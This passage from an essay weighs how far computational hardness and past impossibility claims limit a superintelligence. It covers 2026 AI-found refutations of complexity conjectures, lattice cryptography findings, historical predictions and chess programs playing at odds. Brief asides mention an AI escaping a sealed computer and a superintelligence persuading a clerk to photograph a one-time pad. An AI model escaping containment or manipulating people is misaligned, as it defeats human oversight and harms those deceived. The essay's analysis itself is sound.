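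Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3,358. By Elo's formula, the program should score about 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Machines have mastered chess and Go, which are hard in exactly the way that Myhrvold thought would protect mathematicians.

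The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that if P does not equal NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as computers. He adds that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from hardness alone that a superintelligence would be weak. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could solve any particular hard problem, since some problems may be hard in ordinary cases too. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) makes the same distinction, though it predicts that a superintelligence would keep running into problems with no shortcut. It describes the general results as "theorems about the worst case, not about your case" and says that "no shortcut known" is usually "a status, not a verdict".

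Gwern mentions that a supposed limit might depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false. He ranks this as the least useful of the ways he lists to get around a hard problem. The events of October 2026 fit that ranking well.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition involves three variables and can be met in any of three ways, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, which for 100 variables is about 10^30. Before 2026 the best methods needed about 1.31^*n* steps in the worst case, or roughly 2^(0.39*n*).

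In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is some number *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. If it is true, people might still lower the constant in the exponent below 0.39, but they could not keep lowering it towards zero.

OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

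2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where the O allows for a constant multiplier in the exponent. Divide the exponent by *n*, and what remains is a multiple of log log *n* / √log *n*. This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any *c* that a defender of the hypothesis might choose. The algorithm also works when each condition involves four variables, or any other fixed number. It therefore refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis too, which says that as the conditions get longer, the best possible method gets close to trying all 2^*n* choices.

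A day later, Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal research version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or fragments of words, in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Both companies also produced computer-checkable versions of their proofs in a language called Lean.

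Human experts soon found simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published one that takes 18 pages and uses only elementary methods. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but describe the main ideas behind their construction as their own.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

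The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A method taught in algorithms courses takes about *n*² steps, or a trillion for a list of a million numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of the *n* places on a map, and the classic methods take about *n*³ steps. Researchers had looked for faster methods for decades and gained very little, and many came to believe that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3 at all.

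*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about *n*^2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it.

Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a third, so a fast method for the third would give fast methods for both. The third problem involves a network with two large groups of *N* points and a small middle group of *D* points. For chosen pairs of points, one from each large group, the task is to count the middle points connected to both.

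In matrix form, the answers are entries in an *N* by *N* table, which is the product of two long, thin matrices. Suppose somebody needs only *N*²/√*D* of the entries. Computing them one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps. The best method for computing the whole table takes about *N*² steps, but most of that work goes into entries nobody needs. Claude's algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits a large multiplication into smaller ones. Claude's version skips every branch that contributes only to unneeded entries. When *D* is small enough compared with *N*, it takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

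Most of the ingredients were more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked came from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage.

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then presented a different 3SUM algorithm, explained in about five pages. Its main trick had appeared in 2010 in work on another problem. The method also refutes the usual conjecture about finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed that as an open question and suggested a reason progress was difficult.

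Decades of failure by able people therefore turned out to be weak evidence that no better method existed. They already had the necessary facts but had not put them together. In Yudkowsky's terms, this case shows ordinary rather than strong uncontainability, because specialists recognised the method as workable once they saw it, and some improved it within weeks.

### The conjecture that turned out to be true

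OpenAI's systems also proved a famous hardness conjecture, which Subhash Khot made in 2002 about unique games. In a unique game, each of many variables must take one of several colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of either one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find one. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. For example, the conjecture says that with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from games in which none obeys even 1%. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

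The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it implies limits on approximation. For the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, a known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless P equals NP. Gwern recommends approximation as a way round hard problems, but mathematicians have now proved that it has a limit here in the worst case. A program could still do much better than 87.8% on real networks.

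OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, with a version in Lean. The limit it gives is conditional, because if P turned out to equal NP, fast and exact methods would exist for all these problems.

### How experts had judged the conjectures

About two years before the results came out, Gasarch wrote down why he believed several of these conjectures. He published the document only after the results, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had believed the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. He calls himself "1-for-4" because only Unique Games survived.

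The document gives two reasons for believing the three conjectures that fell. The first was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any, which Gasarch said was not mathematical evidence but was worth noting. The second was his own opinion. He also believed that P does not equal NP for a reason he found more compelling, which is that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He wished he had a theorem of that kind for the other conjectures.

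Researchers had found reductions linking all-pairs shortest paths to many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare the structures of RNA molecules. A much faster algorithm for any of these problems would give faster algorithms for all of them. People in different fields had failed to find one, which made the conjecture that none existed look well supported. Once Claude found such an algorithm, the same reductions gave faster methods for dozens of problems.

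Experts were not good at telling which conjectures were weakest, either. A hint about 3SUM came from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who mentioned in an interview on The Peterman Post a "weird model" of computing in which people could already solve it much faster. All-pairs shortest paths also has unusually fast methods in such models, while 3-SAT and its relatives do not. Alman and Vassilevska Williams took this difference as a sign that refuting the conjectures about SAT might need other techniques. They may have been right about the techniques, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in the same month.

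Williams had published numerical odds in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018). Four of them bear on what has happened since.

| Claim | Williams's probability, 2018 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices add no power to programs with very little memory | 95% | Proved |
| P does not equal NP | 80% | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | Refuted |
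| Strong version of the hypothesis | 25% | Refuted |

Williams was wrong about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though he gave the actual result a 30% chance. He was more sceptical than most of his colleagues, which helped his forecast on the strong version of the hypothesis. In 2018, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that Williams's 20% chance that P equals NP was nearly 20% too high.

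The table has a surprising consequence. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true, P could not equal NP. So of the 80% that Williams gave to P ≠ NP, 70 points belonged to worlds where the hypothesis is true and only 10 to worlds where it is false. Now that we know it is false, his figures imply that the probability of P ≠ NP is

(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33.

Williams warned that his numbers were not rigorous and that their ranking mattered more than their size. The calculation also doesn't account for how the hypothesis failed. OpenAI's algorithm is only just faster than exponential, and so far slower than the polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT that would exist if P equalled NP. Someone who believed that P ≠ NP should probably be somewhat less confident than before, but not as doubtful as the formula implies.

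### What did not change

An algorithm that is faster for large enough inputs can still be useless for every input anyone has. Suppose the logarithms are base 2 and the constant in OpenAI's exponent is 1. For a problem with as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe, the new running time would be about 2^(0.49*n*), which is still slower than the old methods' 2^(0.39*n*).

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien (2026) finds that one version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility whenever the problem has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). That number has 39,457 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does the same below 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store a problem large enough for either version to do anything other than try every possibility.

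The 3SUM result makes little practical difference either. For a billion numbers, replacing *n*² with *n*^1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps, and halving the steps would require a list whose length is a 377-digit number. Even these figures overstate the improvement, because they ignore constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Later algorithms may do better, but in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT method will ever beat the programs engineers already use.

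The faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up travelling salesman problems, as Fortnow explains, because translating a tour of *n* cities into 3-SAT takes far more than *n* variables. If it takes about *n*², for instance, an algorithm slightly faster than 2^(*n*²) is still much slower than the 2^*n* that a direct method takes. Many other hardness claims that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost that support, but they may still be true.

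P versus NP remains open. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he still believes P ≠ NP and expects to see no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, and he thinks nobody has a good way to begin. A reader replied in the comments that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The reader added that people might once have made the same argument as Fortnow about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it. Fortnow's own record gives the objection some weight, because in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine it finding proofs itself within five years.

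Even so, the theorem provers had limits. The October release that included the Unique Games proof contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, and its results lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. But the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026).

### How far four cases can take us

Three of the four hardness conjectures Gasarch chose were false, but that is not a reliable estimate of the rate for all hardness conjectures, because he chose famous ones that he had believed and that AI systems had just settled. Two of the three failures also came from one algorithm, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

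The settled conjectures are also a biased sample. A hardness conjecture sets an upper bound on what algorithms can do, so it is usually easier to refute than to prove. Suppose that 90 out of 100 conjectures are true, and that AI systems refute half of the false ones but prove only one of the true ones. Five of the six settled conjectures would then be false, although most of the 100 are true. Unique Games was an exception because OpenAI's system could prove it by finding one translation from known hard problems into unique games, without examining every possible algorithm.

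A fairer test would take a years-old list of hardness conjectures, with experts' confidence in each, and count how many have since been disproved. Several well-known ones have not been, including the conjecture about how hard it is to find four numbers that add up to zero.

Specialists expected some limits to last mainly because people had failed to break them, and AI systems well short of superintelligence have now broken those limits. A claim that a superintelligence could not beat a certain running time therefore deserves much less confidence if it rests on such failures than if someone has proved it for every algorithm. A proof justifies full confidence, provided it covers the task in question.

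People can also make a conjecture safer by claiming less. Gasarch suggests replacing the fallen 3SUM conjecture with the claim that no algorithm takes far fewer than *n*^1.5 steps, at least until AI finds a slightly faster one. For a million numbers, the new conjecture would allow an algorithm a thousand times as fast as any the old one allowed, so it limits a superintelligence much less.

### Cryptography

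Hardness matters most in practice in cryptography, where the usual ways around it help less. An almost correct key normally won't decrypt anything, whereas a tour slightly longer than the shortest is still useful. Cryptographers also generate keys by picking random problems from families they expect to be hard in nearly every case, so an attacker can't count on getting an easy one. Nobody has proved that any of the families in common use is hard. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because it would concern only the worst case.

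Some newer cryptographic systems rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems to be very slow, even for a quantum computer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

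The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing on secret keys and for digital signatures. They expect the attack to improve, but advise organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, also assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

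The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) followed two days later. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

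Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), the agency also saw no immediate threat and described the discovery as separate from the lattice papers. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

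The switch replaces some unproved assumptions with others that have held up better so far. One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption. The sender combines the message with a random key that is at least as long and never uses that key again. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the coded text then reveals nothing about the message except its length, because every message of that length is equally compatible with it. Even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could learn no more from the coded text than anyone else could.

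Few people use one-time pads, because sender and receiver have to share a huge amount of key in advance and keep it secret. Gwern lists some of the ways the National Security Agency has got at encrypted material without solving any hard mathematical problem, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapping cables and stealing keys. Shannon's theorem does not rule out a superintelligence persuading a clerk to photograph the pad.

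## How past claims of impossibility turned out

People who doubt upper bounds on what a superintelligence could do often mention eminent scientists who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected such stories in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds of error, "failures of nerve" and "failures of imagination". Fabius Maximus reprints the chapter on the first in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and the chapter on the second in *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017).

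A failure of nerve is a refusal to accept what known facts imply. In 1926, for example, Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that shooting a projectile to the Moon was impossible. He wrote that a gram of matter moving fast enough to escape the Earth has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. His figures were about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape along with the payload, so a rocket can burn many grams of it close to the Earth to send one gram away. Clarke points out that rocket pioneers had published the correct calculations years earlier.

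A failure of imagination happens when somebody reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered, an unknown unknown. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would check every known source of energy, find that none could do this, and call the idea nonsense. This is also an example of strong uncontainability, because the scientist would not recognise the plan as workable even after hearing it.

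### Comte on the stars

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835) that we could never by any means study the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Because sight is the only sense that reaches them, he thought people could work out their shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but that studying their chemistry required some other kind of examination.

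Astronomers proved Comte wrong using only the light from the Sun and stars. Hot sodium vapour gives off yellow light at two precise wavelengths, and cooler sodium vapour absorbs light at the same two. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched these wavelengths to dark lines in sunlight and inferred that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about fifty stars, according to Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran but were wrong about four. Astronomers could not reliably measure how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth century, because they first had to understand atoms much better.

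Clarke classes Comte's claim as a failure of imagination and says nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. But Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped dark lines in sunlight, and by 1823 he had found that the spectra of some bright stars differ. Hearnshaw calls Fraunhofer's papers the first small clues that Comte might be wrong, and thinks Comte had not read them. Comte could have avoided the mistake by following his own advice to suspend judgement when one cannot tell whether observation will ever settle a question, but he was sure that it would never settle this one.

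### Newcomb on flying machines

In an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He thought he had shown this as conclusively as anyone can show a physical fact. The essay comes mainly from an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. Eight weeks later, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights.

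Newcomb's main argument started from a true law. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing must hold up twice the weight. However, lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed helps, but he pictured a wing ten feet square moving at up to a few hundred feet a second, and thought a pilot who slowed down to land would fall "a dead mass". The Wrights used about five times as much wing and flew more slowly. Orville's telegram home, reproduced in *The Achievement of Flight*, gives their average speed through the air as 31 miles an hour, or 45 feet a second. Otto Lilienthal had already shown that a pilot could land without an engine, by making some two thousand glides in the 1890s.

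This was a failure of nerve, since the facts Newcomb needed were available. Yet he was humble about undiscovered facts. He wrote that only a bold prophet would set limits to future discoveries, and his *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) suggested that "some new metal or some new force" might make flight possible. He was wrong about what people could do without such discoveries.

A few years after the first flights, another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake about speed. An aeroplane then needed 30 horsepower to fly at 40 miles an hour. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed, so at 100 miles an hour it would need

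30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower.

Pickering's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that aeroplanes would keep the same shape. In 1913 a smoother French racing aeroplane exceeded 120 miles an hour with an engine of about 160 horsepower. Pickering also predicted that even if an aeroplane could carry one or two passengers across the Atlantic, only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. Airlines started selling transatlantic tickets in 1939, and within a few decades ordinary holidaymakers were buying them.

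### Rutherford on atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which a machine fired protons at atoms (Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, but *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that only about one proton in a hundred million did so. At that rate, a beam of million-volt protons uses about six million times as much energy as it releases. Rutherford was right about this method, and nobody has since got more energy out of it than they put in.

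Whether Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy in general depends on which report of his words we use. The version that Badash and colleagues quote limits his claim to the means and knowledge of the time. A biography quoted in the notes to Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, gives a stronger version, in which he believed that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford played down the prospect on purpose because he feared a new weapon.

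The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought about it as he walked around London. Nuclei repel protons, which have an electric charge, but not neutrons, which have none. As he crossed a street, Szilard realized that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. After eighty doublings, as many nuclei would be splitting at once as there are in about half a kilogram of uranium.

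Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. His patent also relied on particles nobody had found, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog argues that people in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed it. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and four years later physicists in Chicago ran a chain reaction.

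Clarke calls Rutherford's remark a failure of imagination, but some physicists had recognised what was missing. In 1934 Lev Landau said that a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them would be enough. Rutherford himself said in 1936 that neutrons opened up new possibilities. For these physicists, a chain reaction was a known unknown. The splitting of uranium was closer to an unknown unknown, because hardly anyone had suggested that a heavy nucleus might break in two.

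In 1939, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he put the chance at 10 percent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 10 percent estimate is much easier to defend than a claim of impossibility, because things with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often.

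### Claims that have held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle, double the cube, trisect an angle or build a perpetual motion machine. The academy turned out to be right that all four were impossible, although nobody had yet proved it for the three geometrical tasks, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s.

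To square a circle is to draw a square of the same area with only a ruler and compass. If the circle has a radius of 1, the square needs sides of length √π. These tools can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by ordinary arithmetic and repeated square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any nonzero polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and this rules out √π as such a length. This proof of impossibility covers only constructions with a ruler and compass. Someone who can also roll a wheel of radius 1 through half a turn can mark off a length of exactly π and then construct the square.

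The conservation of energy, a tested law, rules out perpetual motion. Around 1903 the law seemed to be in doubt, because Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. Newcomb wrote that radium seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". But the heat came from energy stored in the nucleus, and the supply is limited, since half of the radium atoms decay every 1,600 years. Clarke's imaginary scientist of 1890 was similarly right that energy can't come from nothing, but wrong to think that people knew all its sources.

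The rule against faster-than-light signals has survived for more than a century. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, had arrived some 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They later traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable in their timing equipment.

| Claim | Ground for it | Result so far |
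|---|---|---|
| Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass | Theorem | Held |
| Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine | Tested law | Held |
| Nobody can send a signal faster than light | Tested law | Held |
| Nobody can learn what stars are made of (Comte) | No known method | Failed within 30 years |
| Nobody can fly far with known materials and forces (Newcomb) | No known method | Failed within a few years |
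| Nobody can get useful power from atoms (Rutherford, in the stronger version) | No known method | Failed |
| Only the very rich could afford to fly the Atlantic (Pickering) | Cost | Failed |

Ranking these claims by the strength of their grounds sorts them correctly, but most were chosen because they are famous, and others fit less neatly. Claims with weak grounds are sometimes true. Squaring the circle is impossible, for example, but in 1775 the case against it was that nobody had managed it.

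Even claims that seem well supported can fail. Physicists long assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish between left and right, and many experiments supported this assumption. Nobody had tested it for the force that causes the radioactive decay of cobalt, however, and in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found that this decay does distinguish between them. A contributor to the forum thread *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had good theoretical grounds for thinking that such a flat crystal would be unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one in 2004. According to the contributor, the theory was correct for sheets of essentially infinite size.

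Bickerton, Newcomb and Pickering also relied on true laws, but each added a false assumption about how engineers would have to build the machine. A claim should therefore be ranked by its weakest premise, even if the speaker mentions only the strongest.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

Clarke proposed as a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, the scientist is "very probably wrong". His examples can't show how probable this is, because he chose them by looking for mistakes. People often quote Newcomb's sentence about flight, but few remember that in the same essay he dismissed a balloon held up by a vacuum instead of gas. Newcomb thought no known material light enough to float would withstand the air pressure, and nobody has flown in such a balloon. In *Is the Airship Coming?* he also recalls that Congress paid for an expedition to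 Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite. The public ridiculed the scientists who correctly called this absurd.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading a list of famous mistakes can be. Suppose a fraction *f* of all impossibility claims are false, and people are *k* times as likely to remember a false claim as a true one. Among the remembered claims, the odds that one is false are

*k* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

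Suppose 5% of claims that something is impossible are false, and false claims are 200 times as likely to be remembered as true ones. Then about 91% of the remembered claims are false. If false claims are only 20 times as likely to be remembered, about half of the remembered claims are false. Nobody has measured this ratio, so we can't use the remembered claims to work out what share of all such claims are false.

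Other biases make claims of impossibility look more reliable than they are. A false claim may discourage the people who would have refuted it, and so survive. A claim made last year has also had little time to be refuted.

To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose claims without knowing how they turned out. For example, they might take every statement of impossibility in certain journals between 1880 and 1930 and record the reason given for it and how confident the writer was. They would also need each claim's exact wording, year, difficulty and outcome, which all have columns in a scored list of past forecasts compiled by the research firm Arb. The wording matters because one version of Rutherford's remark would count as a success and another as a failure. Finally, they would have to separate untested claims from those that have survived serious attempts to refute them.

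Badash and colleagues come closer to this than Clarke does, because they collected opinions over four decades on both sides of one question, whether people could release the energy in atoms. The chemist Frederick Soddy was warning about this energy by 1903, and in 1922 the physicist Francis Aston hoped that people would learn to release it. Albert Einstein was discouraging in 1934, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Less than three years later, Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission. Leading experts therefore disagreed, and they didn't become more hopeful as the discovery approached. But this is still a single question, and historians study it because the answer turned out to be yes.

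Although Newcomb was wrong about flying, he rightly objected to the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible".

### Whether limits fall when theories do

Philosophers have a more general argument from past mistakes. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) attacked the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. Physicists in Newcomb's time, for example, very successfully explained light as waves in an invisible substance called the ether, which does not seem to exist. The pessimistic induction concludes from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false too.

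Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to real things, we could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He didn't count a fair sample, so his ratio has the same weakness as Clarke's law. Other philosophers accept his examples but draw a milder conclusion. *In defense of convergent realism* (Hardin and Rosenberg, 1982) argues that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers, 2013) discusses the popular reply that the parts of a false theory responsible for its success are themselves approximately true. Augustin Fresnel, for instance, derived his formulas for how much light glass reflects from an ether theory, and lens designers still use them. Such parts are easy to pick out afterwards, but the reply would be more useful for judging present theories if we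 could pick them out in advance. Vickers considers a method for identifying at least some of them.

A limit can outlast the theory that led to it. Carnot worked out his limit on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid called caloric. His argument depended mainly on the impossibility of perpetual motion. An engine more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures could drive the reversible engine backwards, restore the heat it had used, and still have work left over. Later physicists replaced caloric with the laws of thermodynamics, and the limit still stands.

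The pessimistic induction is therefore a reason to expect physicists' concepts to change, but a limit fails only if the new theory allows the feat it rules out. Often the new theory doesn't, just as relativity left Newton's theory a good approximation at everyday speeds. To argue from history against a tested limit, a critic would need examples of limits that passed severe tests and then failed under the same conditions. The mistakes by Comte, Newcomb and Rutherford are not such examples.

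Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of, which works only if they have thought of the true one. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well. The planetary observations that supported Newton's theory in 1750, for example, would also have supported general relativity, which nobody had yet conceived of. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

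Critics reply that there are far more scientists now, with more varied ideas, so they may miss fewer alternatives. They also say that scientists accept some theories on direct evidence, not only by ruling out alternatives. How much these replies help depends on the field, since a large community can still overlook the same possibility, as physicists did with the splitting of uranium.

Stanford's argument most weakens limits that people infer by rejecting methods one by one. Comte did this when he found no way to examine the chemistry of something he could only see, and so did the engineer who thought an AI couldn't escape from a sealed computer. The argument weakens the conservation of energy less, because that law doesn't depend on rejecting a list of machines. Physicists might still have missed a theory that differs from theirs only in cases nobody has measured, such as radioactive cobalt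 before Wu's experiment.

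## What AI systems that beat human experts have shown

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016. If experts can follow how these programs win, that is some reason to expect a superintelligence's methods to look familiar too. Ted Sanders, who expects a superintelligence's energy industry to resemble ours, uses chess to make this argument in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* ANI (artificial narrow intelligence) excels at one kind of task, while AGI (artificial general intelligence) can handle most kinds.

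Sanders's main example is AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind revealed in 2017. It learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and then beat Stockfish, the leading program of the time. Yet it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Like human players, it controlled the centre, won pieces and kept its king safe, but more consistently. Experts can usually give reasons for its moves, though sometimes only after playing out a few continuations. Grandmasters learned from it to push the pawn near the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns, but they didn't learn a secret way to win.

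*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports similar signs inside the program. The researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers in its neural network, although its training did not reward thinking like a person. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result for another chess network. The researchers could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength and which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". That network plays at about the level of a grandmaster, so a program can work in an unfamiliar way and still play no better than people do.

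### Playing without a queen

Sanders also argues that superhuman skill can't make up for a large enough disadvantage. He puts AlphaZero's Elo rating at about 3,500 and, using an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, values each pawn at about 200 points. Losing its queen would then reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would be 1,000 points ahead and, by Elo's formula, should score more than 99%.

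Kaufman has since helped run many games of this kind with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Volunteers trained versions of it to start with pieces missing. In May 2025 one of these versions played Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, in online blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. It started without a knight and won 14–2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025).

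Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which people had much longer to think, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, and the result implies that a player rated about 2,320 would have broken even against Leela with that handicap.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a series of 30 blitz games against a version of Leela that started without its queen, while the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed he allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, with 20 points to 14.

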